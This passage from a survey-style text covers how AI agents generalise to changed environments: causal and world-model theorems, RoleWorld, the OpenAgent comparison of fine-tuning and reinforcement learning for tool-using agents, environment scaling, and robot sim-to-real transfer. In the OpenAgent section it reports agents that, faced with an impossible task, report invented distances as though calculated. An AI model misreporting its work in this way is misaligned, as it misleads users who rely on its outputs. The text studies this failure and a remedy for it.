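The theorems also limit what any training method can do. If an agent trained only in the first building could adapt to changes in both the signs and the doors, an experimenter could use its policies to discover which one affects the other. Since the data from that building don't contain this information, no method can produce such an agent from them without further assumptions. Richens and Everitt add that unlabelled observations from the new setting can sometimes supply the missing information. For example, if builders rehang some doors and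 the decorator's signs change to match, the signs evidently depend on how the doors are hung.

The researchers tested the recovery procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each environment had two possible decisions and two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. The simulated agent picked at random whenever the worse decision was within its permitted regret. When that regret was 30% of the difference in value between the two decisions before the change, the procedure identified the right causal direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that the procedure works with imperfect agents, but little evidence about trained neural networks, because the researchers calculated the agent's decisions directly from the true environment.

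### What the causal theorems leave out

Theorems 1 and 2 apply only if the agent's decision doesn't alter the part of the environment that determines its result. This condition holds for predicting which way a door opens or sorting photographs, but not for a robot that changes what it will face next as it walks through a building. The condition therefore excludes most of robotics and reinforcement learning. Richens and Everitt expected the results to extend to such cases, since the condition serves mainly to simplify the proofs, but they did not prove it.

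The goal also stays the same throughout, so the first two theorems don't cover a robot that must start locking doors, or an agent whose intended goal fails to carry over. They don't cover new variables either, such as a keypad, because the oracle can respond only to changes in variables already on the list. The theorems therefore cover a very large set of possible changes, but not open-world uncertainty, in which nobody knows all the possibilities.

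The agent must also cope with every permitted change to every relevant variable. A robot that will face only new colour schemes can follow the hinge. It would judge 90% of doors correctly in both buildings, compared with 95% for a robot that knew what the colours meant in each. It would not need to know why signs have their colours. Richens and Everitt write, "There is no robust control without 'understanding'", meaning a causal model. For the limited robustness that most designers want, their theorems support only the weaker claim that the agent must know some of the causes.

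Finally, the argument assumes that someone tells the agent which change has taken place. This doesn't weaken the case that causal knowledge is necessary, because an unannounced change is harder to cope with and requires at least the same knowledge. But the assumption matters a great deal for Theorem 3. If nobody told a robot about the second decorator, it would still follow the signs and misjudge 95% of the doors, even with a perfect causal model of the first building. If someone told it that the colours were reversed, it could read them the other way and judge 95% correctly.

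### Agents that pursue many goals in one environment

A later paper, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), covers agents whose actions do change their environment. It proves that an agent that achieves a wide enough range of long goals must have an internal model of its world. This limits Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from acting and reacting without any internal picture of the world.

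The term "world model" has no settled meaning, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that even a policy can count as containing one. Richens and colleagues define it narrowly as an estimate of how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent always acts the same way in the same circumstances. Each of its goals is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the lobby and then opening the fire door, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth n is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

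The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − f times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, then the agent's choices alone determine an estimate of P whose error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)))

Suppose a push opens a certain door 90% of the time, and the agent falls at most 10% short of the best possible success rate. If the agent manages goals of depth 11, the estimate of how often a push opens the door is off by at most 14 percentage points. At depth 101, the error is at most 4.5 points. Even if the agent falls 90% short at depth 101, the estimate is within about 13 points.

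As with the fire door, the proof relies on the point at which the agent's choice changes. The experimenter gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. Over 100 pushes, the door must open at most k times or more than k times, and the agent's first action commits it to one of these. A good agent bets on more than 80 openings if k is 80, and on at most 95 if k is 95. Its choice will change at a value of k close to 90, and dividing that value by 100 gives an estimate of P.

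The bound is loose for rare events. If a door jams once in 1,000 pushes, the agent that falls 10% short at depth 101 could be wrong about that rate by nearly 0.5 percentage points, almost five times the true figure. A capable agent may therefore know nothing about the rare cases that matter most for safety. Richens and colleagues also proved that the theorem does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate results, because their choices place no useful limit on any of the probabilities. Such an agent needs to know only that pushing works better than pulling, not how often either works. Brooks's view could therefore still hold for short tasks.

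In the experiment, agents were trained on random movements through a generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and a model of the environment was then recovered from their choices. The model's average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had learned to achieve. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, so good average performance seems to be enough to recover a model in practice, at least in an environment this small.

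### Objections and extensions

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see everything, so two of the assumptions are hard to meet. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both. The behavior of an agent that acts at random still reveals a model of its environment, though a less accurate one, provided that the agent achieves more than half of the best possible success rate. The proof needs this limit because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two options in every either-or goal would achieve half of that rate and reveal nothing.

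Cifuentes also showed that a much smaller set of goals is enough for agents that don't act at random. Each goal is a choice between only two sequences, such as a run of openings and a run of failures. If an agent would rather bet on 21 openings in a row than on a single failure, but prefers the single failure to 22 openings, the door must open about 90% of the time.

As he points out, his extension to agents with limited sight is odd because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, which the agent might reach without knowing it, and because the agent has unlimited time. After the first choice, it can act at random until it succeeds. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. Since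 real tasks nearly always have deadlines, the extension is weaker support for claims about deployed agents than its title suggests.

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but they state that this doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan, or settle what the agent knows in any deeper sense. The theorem also doesn't require designers to build a separate world model, since an agent trained only by trial and reward could acquire the same information in its weights. Richens and colleagues still take the result as a reason to build explicit models, because an agent has to learn one anyway.

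The 2025 theorem's most important limit for transfer is that it covers new goals in an unchanged environment. It explains why an agent with many possible goals can't ignore wall colour, though an agent with one goal could. But the model it guarantees describes the old building, and Richens and colleagues show that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge. Suppose the alarm and the lock always change in the same instant. To reach any goal in that building, an agent only has to know how they change together after each of its actions. If an electrician disconnects the alarm from the lock, the agent also has to know which one was controlling the other, and its earlier success doesn't show that it does.

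### Rules kept apart from the objects that follow them

These theorems don't show how to build an agent whose knowledge is divided into the right parts. *RoleWorld* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one attempt. The system stores general rules about how things interact separately from its beliefs about which object fills which role. For example, one role is a source, which yields a material to anyone with the right tool. A tree and a rock can both be sources, though they yield different materials and require different tools.

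A large language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, works out the roles and rules from practice in one version of a survival game and writes instructions for using them. A second model then plays changed versions of the game without the first one's help. The rules and instructions stay fixed, and the player revises only its beliefs about which roles the objects have and the details of each role. When a prediction fails, the system first tries changing a detail, such as which material a tree yields, and reconsiders the role only if no such change explains the result. It accepts a revision only if the new belief fits all observations so far in the game better than the old one.

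The MARS test has an ordinary world and seven changed ones. The changes affect the terrain, the conditions for survival, the order in which tasks depend on each other, or a combination of these. Objects keep their names but may behave differently. For example, cows may attack, or stone may yield diamonds. An agent can earn 22 achievements. Xiao and colleagues ran each method nine times in each world.

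With a small language model, Qwen3-8B, as the player, RoleWorld earned an average reward of 6.5 over the seven worlds. WorldCoder, which writes its model of the world as a program, earned 2.5. Both had practised only in the ordinary world. Three other methods had five practice games in each changed world before the test, and the best of them earned 2.1. With a stronger player, GPT-5.6 Luna, RoleWorld earned 8.1, the best of those three 6.8, and WorldCoder 2.7. The comparison with WorldCoder is fairer because both systems did their early learning with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other three methods learned using only the player's own model, which may explain why they did so much worse with Qwen3-8B.

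Xiao and colleagues also switched off parts of the system, which makes it possible to estimate the functional utility of each kind of knowledge. These are the average rewards with the small model:

| What the player had | Terrain changed | Task order changed | All three changed | Average of seven worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RoleWorld knowledge | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Knowledge from the ordinary world, never revised | 9.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.9 |
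| The same, revising only the details of roles | 6.8 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| The same, revising roles as well | 9.4 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 6.5 |

When only the terrain changed, the old knowledge added over 9 points, and revising it added nothing more. When the task order changed, the old knowledge helped only once the player could reassign roles, adding about 6 points. The rules were still the same in that world, but the player could not use them while it was wrong about which objects they applied to.

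Revising beliefs without instructions to test doubtful ones on purpose also lowered the player's average reward to 3.6, below what it earned with no revision at all. When a hand-written planner replaced the language model and used the same knowledge, the average rose to 12.2. Much of what the system had learned was evidently useful, but the small model couldn't use it well.

In a further experiment, Xiao and colleagues measured how quickly the system recovers from false beliefs. In the ordinary world, where one object can have several roles, they corrupted either the 30 pairings of an object with a role or the 110 details that went with them. After 100 interactions the system had corrected every role, even when 90% of them had been wrong at the start. When 90% of the details began wrong, only about 65% were right after 300 interactions, although the error in the system's predictions had fallen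 from about 51% to 15%. They suggest that roles are easier to correct because a wrong role leads to obviously wrong predictions, whereas a wrong detail may show up only under particular conditions.

RoleWorld had favourable conditions because its designers considered only changes that the existing roles and rules could describe. For example, a cow might start attacking, which is new for a cow but is a kind of interaction the rules already covered. If a changed world contained a kind of interaction absent from the ordinary one, the system could detect that none of its beliefs explained its observations, but it could not write the missing rule.

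## How training makes a software agent's competence brittle or portable

Unlike RoleWorld, most software agents don't keep general rules separate from particular facts. They store what they have learned about using tools in the weights of a language model, so it is hard to tell whether a habit depends on what a tool does or only on its name. (A *tool* is a program the agent can call, for example to look up an address.) Developers train these agents by imitation, by trial and reward, or by one and then the other. Each method lets the agent ignore different things, which affects which changes it can handle later.

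### What each training method lets an agent ignore

Imitation is usually done by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers collect recordings of successful work and train the model to give a high probability to each recorded word. If the model gives a word probability p, the penalty is −ln p, which is 0.69 for p = 50% and 0.01 for p = 99%.

Suppose an agent has to find a shop's location from its phone number. In the recording, the expert calls a tool named `caller_id_lookup` to get the shop's name, and then `search_map_coordinates` to get its location. The penalty depends on whether the model predicts these calls, not on how it arrives at them. If each name always goes with the same function, the model can learn to choose tools by name without using their descriptions. If every call in the recordings succeeds, it can also predict the calls without learning to handle failures.

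A common method of reinforcement learning, called GRPO, has the agent attempt each question several times. A program scores the attempts, and GRPO compares the reward r for each one with the others:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the agent more likely to act as it did in the successful attempts. If all eight earn the same reward, the agent learns nothing from that question.

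An agent trained by reward doesn't have to work the way an expert would. It also has more reason to use error messages than an imitator, which doesn't practise on its own mistakes and whose errors can therefore compound over long tasks. The agent trained by reward causes errors in its own attempts and earns more when it recovers from them. But if every training question has an answer, giving up never earns the reward for a correct one, so the agent can ignore the possibility that a task is impossible.

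### The OpenAgent tests

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in a study presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference. In the problem they call *OpenAgent*, a tool-using agent has to work after a change in the users' questions, the tools, the tools' feedback, or the whole subject area. They used each method to train copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, until performance levelled off under unchanged conditions.

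The agents worked in a sandbox, a simulated environment in which the researchers controlled every tool. It contained public data about places in Beijing, but the researchers replaced the names and phone numbers with random strings so that the model couldn't answer from memory. Each of the 12 tools did one lookup or calculation, and each question took one to six steps. The researchers trained the agents on 6,050 questions, tested them on 880 about different places, and kept the test changes out of the training data.

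The table shows the percentage of test questions each agent answered correctly. Where the researchers changed several tools one at a time, it gives the average.

| Test | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Question reworded | 20.9 | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| Question padded with irrelevant text | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
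| Familiar tool name, changed description | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Random tool name | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Tool returns nothing | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Error message names another tool | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Different discount in a price tool | 29.2 | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| Reversed tool order | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Medical questions and tools | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

By the end of training, both methods had positive transfer in every test. Reinforcement learning added 62 points when nothing changed, and between 61 and 66 points with random names, redirection to another tool, a different discount, or medical questions. Supervised fine-tuning added 53 points when nothing changed, but only 34 with redirection and 32 with medical questions.

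In the test with a familiar name, the researchers kept the name of a tool called `get_adult_cost_by_name` but changed its description to say that it now calculated only service fees. Another tool with an unfamiliar name gave the ticket price, so an agent that chose by name instead of reading the descriptions would pick the wrong tool. The other test used random names such as `Tool_r6t7`, so the agent had to use the descriptions. Supervised fine-tuning did worse in both tests, which supports the researchers' view that it had tied the agent's choices to particular names.

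With redirection, the old tool returned an error message naming its replacement. Lv and colleagues scored how quickly the agents gave up on the old tool, giving 1 for switching after the first failure and 0.37 for switching after the second. The untrained model averaged 0.90, the reinforcement-learning agent 0.99 and the supervised agent only 0.21. Supervised fine-tuning had therefore removed the model's useful habit of switching quickly. When the distance tool moved, the supervised agent's overall accuracy fell by 24 points. Only about 28% of the questions concerned distances, so it must have failed most of those.

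In one recorded case, the distance tool returned an error message with a new requirement that a setting called "mode" be 3. The reinforcement-learning agent repeated the call with that value. The supervised agent invented an explanation about main points and sub-points and then looked up an unrelated phone number.

Both agents lost about half their accuracy when the tool order was reversed. In training, they could use a name to get coordinates, coordinates to get a phone number, and a phone number to get a name. In the test, the lookups ran the other way. The tool descriptions gave the new order, but the agents often failed because they carried on as if the old one still applied. The supervised agent did worse than the untrained model for much of its training, with 13.4% correct after 400 steps, compared with 20.2% before training. Its accuracy then jumped from 15.1% to 39.7% between steps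 600 and 800, so the final figure may depend heavily on when training stopped.

Both agents also handled impossible tasks badly. When the distance tool failed and there was no alternative, the supervised agent reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres as if it had calculated the figure. In one response, the reinforcement-learning agent recognised that the tool was unavailable but assumed a distance of about 10,000 metres. It correctly refused in other cases, but not often enough to be reliable. Lv and colleagues attribute this to rewards designed as if every problem had a solution.

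The reinforcement-learning agent didn't do better on every test. Irrelevant text in the questions lowered its score by 30 points, compared with 7 for the supervised agent. It is also less clear than the researchers suggest that longer training made the agents more brittle. When a familiar tool had a new description, the reinforcement-learning agent's accuracy rose from 48% to 69% as training progressed, so the later version is better for someone who has to use it. The share of its normal accuracy that it kept fell from 89% to 75% because its normal accuracy rose even faster.

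### Training on things that go wrong

Lv and colleagues then tried to repair supervised fine-tuning by changing its examples. Their method, *Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning*, replaces 30% of the clean recordings with altered ones. A program makes three kinds of alteration:

- It inserts unexpected feedback, such as a message that a tool has moved, followed by the right response.
- It inserts an error that the agent cannot get around, followed by a refusal.
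- It rewrites the names and descriptions of tools without changing what they do.

The next table shows the results after 800 training steps. The first three rows give the change in accuracy as a percentage of accuracy under unchanged conditions. For example, −50.4% means that an agent's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 40.8%. The last row gives the percentage of impossible tasks that the agent correctly refused.

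| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | All alterations | Feedback only | Refusals only | Names and descriptions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar name, changed description | −50.4 | −4.1 | −30.1 | −38.9 | −14.9 |
| Redirection to another tool | −45.3 | −5.3 | −3.2 | −36.5 | −34.2 |
| Reversed tool order (as labelled) | −28.0 | −9.8 | −27.0 | −31.7 | −10.6 |
| Impossible task refused | 0.2 | 99.6 | 1.7 | 99.2 | 2.1 |

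Training on each kind of alteration mainly fixed the corresponding kind of failure. Examples of unexpected feedback nearly eliminated redirection failures, but agents trained on them still refused only 1.7% of impossible tasks. Examples of refusal helped agents refuse impossible tasks but did little for redirection. The agent trained on all the alterations kept about 95% of its accuracy when an error message sent it to another tool, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse after every error.

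The remedy may do less for reversed tool order than it appears to in the table. The −28.0% for ordinary fine-tuning in the third row matches the detailed result for medical questions, so the row probably describes those. With reversed order, the same agent lost about 52% of its accuracy, and it is unclear how much the method helps in that case. The first row gives the worst of three tools, and the average loss across the three was about 39%. The −45.3% for redirection matches none of the detailed results for those tools, where the largest loss was about 41%.

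The share of altered recordings also mattered. The agent refused 90.4% of impossible tasks when the share was 20%, and 96.4% when it was 40%. Both shares led to slightly larger losses in the other tests than a 30% share did. Lv and colleagues suggest that too many altered examples dilute the lessons about ordinary work.

The training alterations were generated without using the specific changes in the test, but both training and test included redirected tools and errors with no way around them. The high refusal rate therefore shows mainly that developers can fix a failure they have thought of.

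The study used one model with about 7 billion weights and a small set of artificial tools, so a larger model or a less tidy environment could give different results. When the researchers replaced the distance tool with a real mapping service and retrained the agents, they saw the same general patterns, which makes it less likely that the sandbox's artificial responses caused those patterns. They did not report adding impossible tasks or altered tools to reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show which training method would do better if both included them.

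### Whether imitation only memorises

The OpenAgent results partly support the claim that Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made in the title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, and RL is reinforcement learning). They first trained a language model with SFT, then continued training it with either SFT or RL. Finally, they changed a rule and stated the new one in the instructions.

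In one task, the model had to combine four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Accuracy under the new rule rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with reinforcement learning and fell to 3.4% with further supervised fine-tuning. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use words such as "left" and "right". The share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with supervised fine-tuning.

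The model may still have been able to work out the route despite the sharp drop to 1.3%. If it answered "north" when the instructions required "left", it would have failed even with the right route. The initial supervised fine-tuning was also useful because it taught the model to produce answers in a form that reinforcement learning could then improve.

Later work suggests that the examples matter at least as much as the training method. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) trained models by imitation on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Training on varied instructions helped when the instructions changed, and training on solutions that included the reasoning steps helped with harder problems. With both, imitation matched or beat their reinforcement-learning models. A model that has seen the instructions change can't rely on them staying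 the same, just as an agent that has seen a tool's name change can't rely on the name.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning, and that other comparisons used short training, uneven data or small models. Many also measured whether a model kept its old abilities, not whether it gained new ones that carried over. A method could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

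Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, made the amounts of training data for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning more equal. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 sets of other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning did worse when it had one correct solution per problem, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem, including incorrect ones.

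Hou and colleagues closed most of the gap between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct solutions, matching the number of correct attempts in reinforcement learning. When they added about 98,000 incorrect attempts, the two methods did about equally well. They suggest that wrong answers can contain useful intermediate steps. The larger collections also included more examples of uncommon solution methods, which the model then used more often on other reasoning tasks.

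The best imitation result was better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of its examples came from the model trained with reinforcement learning and the other 10% from a larger model. Imitation could therefore pass on competence gained through reinforcement learning, but the experiment doesn't show that imitation could have produced that competence without reinforcement learning.

Some of the apparent differences in reasoning may also reflect how well the models follow an answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question, the model trained only on the larger model's solutions scored 1.1%. Guessing would score much higher, so the model probably often failed to give an answer the scoring program could recognise. This failure matters to a developer who needs a working agent, but it doesn't mean the model had memorised mathematics instead of learning to reason.

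*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, still accepts that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. It tries to close the gap by filtering the fine-tuning examples. It also cites cases in which training small models on another model's solutions matched or beat reinforcement learning.

An agent trained by imitation is likely to memorise if its demonstrations are clean and repetitive, but this isn't inevitable. Reinforcement learning automatically adds some variety because the agent makes different mistakes and sees what follows, but it doesn't add situations that the environment never produces, such as an impossible task. The mathematics and puzzle experiments don't show how large the remaining difference between imitation and reinforcement learning is for agents that use tools over many steps.

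### Varying the environment as well as the task

If variety in training matters, developers need to decide what to vary. Researchers studied this in games before language-model agents became common. In 2019, OpenAI released Procgen, a set of 16 video games whose levels are generated by a program, so an agent can train on some levels and be tested on others. Agents trained on a few levels often failed on new ones, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to perform as well on new levels as on those they had trained on.

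DeepMind's XLand, from 2021, also varied the goals and the other players. Its agents practised about 700,000 games in 4,000 simulated worlds, and could then score in nearly all the games held back for testing. But the controls and physics were the same in every world, whereas a software agent may find that a service now accepts different commands or returns different information.

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that training must also vary the rules that determine what an agent's actions do. They distinguish between adding trajectories, tasks and environments, which developers often group together as "scaling environments". Trajectories are records of what an agent did and observed. For a robot that opens doors, more attempts at the same doors would add trajectories. Asking it to lock the doors as well would add a task. A building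 where door levers need lifting would add an environment, because the same action would have a different result.

This definition of a new environment depends on what the agent can detect. It compares two environments by running the same test policy in both and measuring how likely each sequence of actions, observations and feedback is. The distance between the environments is the largest difference that any permitted test policy can reveal. If a company rewrites the code behind a booking website but the site responds exactly as before, the distance is zero and the agent has nothing new to learn. If the site starts to require a deposit before it confirms a booking, the distance is greater than zero.

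Zhang, Kong and colleagues also define a measure of how much an agent's performance depends on the original rules. They take the absolute difference between its score in each new environment and its score in the original one, then average these differences. This can detect a dependence on the rules that the average score would not show. For example, an agent that scores 70% in the original environment, 90% in one new environment and 50% in another still averages 70% in the new ones, but the measure gives 20 points.

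Training on more tasks under the original rules does not directly reduce this difference, but that doesn't prove that training under many rules will help with rules the agent has never seen. The paper argues from definitions and includes no training experiment. Its central claim is plausible partly because of results such as OpenAgent's, in which agents that had mastered one set of tools failed when the tools worked differently.

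Zhang, Kong and colleagues accept that more environments aren't always the best investment. A company whose software rarely changes may gain more from a wider range of tasks, and carefully built environments with reliable scores may be more useful than many poor ones. Agents can also learn the quirks of artificial environments. The researchers discuss using ordinary programs or learned world models to make environments in large numbers. Ordinary programs can generate rules that developers can check and repeat exactly. Learned world models can produce a wider range of settings, but it is harder to verify that they behave consistently.

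### Evidence from reaching arbitrary states

The State2State method creates many goals without changing an environment's rules. Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *STATE2STATE*, tested it in two text-based environments. ALFWorld has household tasks such as cleaning and moving objects, and ScienceWorld has simple scientific experiments. A program takes random actions and records the resulting observations. It discards error messages and other unhelpful results, then replays the actions three times to check that they always lead to the same state. The agent then receives a starting situation and one of these observations as its target. It earns a reward of 1 if it reaches a state whose description matches the target, and 0 otherwise.

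Without needing written instructions or demonstrations, the agent learns to bring about many different states, including some that no human task would require. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must have information about how its environment works.

The researchers used this method to prepare models for reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks. It raised Qwen3-4B's final success rate from 86.1% to 92.0% in ALFWorld and from 49.6% to 55.5% in ScienceWorld. The larger Qwen3-8B also improved in both. The preparation was less useful alone. Before any training on ordinary tasks, it lowered Qwen3-4B's ScienceWorld result from 23.6% to 21.0%.

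These comparisons gave the prepared agents extra training. In ScienceWorld, the prepared smaller model needed about 50 steps of ordinary training to reach a score that took the unprepared one about 150. But the preparation took 80 steps, so the total saving was about 20 steps, much less than the 100 apparent on the learning curve.

The experiment on transfer between environments was better controlled. Lei and colleagues first trained the smaller model in ScienceWorld, either on ordinary tasks or with State2State, for the same number of steps. They then trained each version on ordinary tasks in ALFWorld. The average success rates there were:

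| Preparation in ScienceWorld | Later success in ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| None | 86.1% |
| Ordinary tasks | 86.9% |
| State2State | 89.4% |

State2State transferred better than ordinary tasks, but by only 2.6 percentage points, or about seven of the 274 tasks in ALFWorld's test set. Another training run might change that advantage. Every version also practised in ALFWorld before the final measurement, so this tested adaptation rather than transfer without further learning.

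The result complicates the argument for varying rules. Under Zhang, Kong and colleagues' definition, State2State adds tasks within one environment, yet what the agent learned seemed to help it in another. This is probably because the environments have related rules, so practice at changing the state of objects in one can help in the other. If so, the method may be much less useful when the new rules have little in common with the old ones.

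### General rules or more cases

An agent could do better after varied training because it has learned a rule that applies to new cases, or because fewer cases are new to it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues propose describing how far an agent generalises by naming a region within a hierarchy of fields and tasks, such as "ticket booking within travel websites". This would make claims about generalisation easier to compare, but an agent could do well across a region for either reason.

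The OpenAgent remedy is evidence for both explanations. The training altered tool names and descriptions but kept each tool's function the same. It still reduced the loss from 50.4% to 14.9% in the hardest test of descriptions, where a familiar name no longer had its old function. When names vary, memorising them helps less during training, so the agent is more likely to learn to use the description, which is a more general habit than recognising a longer list of names.

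Examples of unexpected feedback taught a less general lesson. The agent learned to switch tools when a message named another one, but it still almost never refused a task when no other tool was available. A general rule such as "check whether the last action worked before continuing" should have helped in both cases. The agent seems to have learned a narrower response to messages containing the next step.

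Variety in training can weaken a shortcut by making it unreliable, but the agent also needs to encounter or discover what to do instead. For example, if tool names are randomized, the agent can still choose a tool by its description. An impossible task, however, requires an action that never appears in the clean recordings.

To separate the effect of varied rules from that of coverage, experimenters need to keep an entire kind of change out of training. Testing an agent on a new tool name after it has practised with a thousand others shows that it can handle new names, but not what it will do when two tools have to be used in the opposite order. An experimenter could train one agent on many names and another on several kinds of rule change, with the same amount of practice, and then reverse the tool order for both. If the second agent did better without having seen a reversal in training,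 that would be evidence that varied rules had taught it something more general than the cases it had practised.

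## Robots and vehicles in places they were not trained in

Trial and error alone is a slow and risky way to teach a robot about every new place. Each time the door robot practises, it has to move a heavy arm and somebody has to shut the door again, and a bad attempt may break the handle or the gripper. A software agent can practise with a thousand renamed tools overnight with little effort. Zhu points out that in the physical world there may be neither easy trials that someone can reset nor an accurate simulator.

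Small changes that nobody would think to mention can also make a robot's practised movement fail, even when the task is the same. Whether a gripper turns a knob or slips off it depends on friction, which changes with dust, moisture and the wear of the gripper's rubber pads. Sunlight from a window can hide the edge of a handle. If someone remounts the camera three degrees off its old angle, the robot's estimate of where a handle one metre away is will be off by about 5 cm.

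### Practice in simulation

Simulation makes practice cheap, but a policy trained in one simulated building may come to depend on details that hold only there, such as the exact force at which a door starts to move. *Domain randomisation* deals with this by changing the simulator for every attempt. For the door robot, a program might draw new values for the door's weight, the friction of the handle, the strength of the motors and the delay before they respond. It might also change the lighting, the colours and the position of the camera. If ξ stands for one complete set of these values, training looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

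average over ξ of V^π(ξ)

V^π is again the policy's expected total reward, here in the world that ξ describes. A policy that relies on one exact friction value does badly in most of these worlds, just as an agent that memorises tool names does badly when the names are random. If the real door's properties lie within the ranges, the real world is effectively another variant.

Simulated training images don't have to look realistic for a network to learn something that carries over to real ones. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues used only simulated images with random textures to train a network to locate objects, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

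In 2018, OpenAI tested how much randomising a simulation helps a robot trained in it to work in the real world. Policies trained entirely in simulation controlled a real robot hand that turned a block to requested positions. With full randomisation, the hand completed an average of 18.8 turns in a row, compared with 1.1 without any. When the researchers kept the simulated physics fixed and randomised everything else, the average was 3.5. These averages are rough because results varied widely between trials. Training with randomisation took about 100 years of simulated practice, compared with about 3 without it.

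Training in a randomized simulation has also prepared legged robots for outdoor terrain. In a study published in 2022, Takahiro Miki and colleagues trained a policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in simulation with random friction, body weights and pushes. They also added errors to the robot's map of the ground, so that the policy learned to rely on what the robot sensed through its legs when the map was wrong. This helps in tall grass, where the map shows the top of the grass as solid ground. The robot completed a 2.2 km mountain hike with 120 m of climbing in 78 minutes, close to the 76 minutes a route planner suggested for a person. The policy controlled how the robot stepped, while outside commands set its speed and direction.

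Without memory, a policy has to compromise between the variants, because a push strong enough for the heaviest door will slam the lightest. If the robot remembers that its first push moved the door less than expected, it can treat the door as heavy and push harder. Zhu notes that past observations help identify how an environment behaves, even when the agent can see everything in it.

Randomisation fails if no setting of the simulator can produce the real effect. Suppose every simulated door has a spring, which resists more the further the door opens, and the springs range from very weak to very strong. The second building has hydraulic closers, which resist more the faster the door moves. No spring strength reproduces this, so widening the range doesn't help, and someone has to add the missing effect to the simulator. More tests in simulation won't reveal the problem, because every door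 in those tests also has a spring.

A policy with a high average success rate across a family of simulated variants can still fail in a particular place, even one within that family. If 5% of the variants have heavy doors that the policy never opens, it can succeed 95% of the time in simulation and then fail at every door in a building where all the doors are heavy.

### π0.5 in unseen homes

Developers can also collect experience from so many real places that little in a new one is unfamiliar. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the company Physical Intelligence built to clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. It is a *vision-language-action model*, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Given the instruction "clean the bedroom", it first writes a short description of the next step, such as "pick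 up the pillow", and then produces the movements for the next second.

The test robots had wheels and two arms. About 400 hours of training data came from robots like these doing chores in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources. These included lighter, fixed arms in other homes, various robots in laboratories, and captioned pictures and questions from the web. People also labelled the steps within long chores. In the second phase, the researchers added examples in which experts talked a robot through a chore step by step.

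Black and colleagues tested how much the number of homes mattered by training versions of the model with mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version saw the same number of unique examples, so adding locations made the data more varied without increasing its amount. The average score on four chores in unseen mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. The version with 104 locations scored about as well as a comparison model trained on data from the test homes.

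This suggests that the robot performed only slightly worse for never having seen the room, although with about 40 trials per version, the test could have missed a gap of several points. Two further versions trained without the data from other robots and the web, and both did significantly worse. One of them had trained in the test homes, but that didn't make up for the lack of broader data.

Each score is the percentage of available points the robot earned, and partly finished chores earn points. With four dishes to move, the robot earns one point for picking up each dish and another for putting it in the sink, so it can score 50% by picking up all four without putting any in the sink. The drawer task gives a point each for picking up an item, opening the drawer, putting the item in and closing the drawer. Putting away laundry is worth three points and making a bed five, two of them for neatness.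 All four chores were in the training data, so the robot was tested in new homes but not on new tasks. The researchers also removed trials they had cancelled for reasons such as lack of time or robot failures, though a customer would probably count a robot breaking down as a failure.

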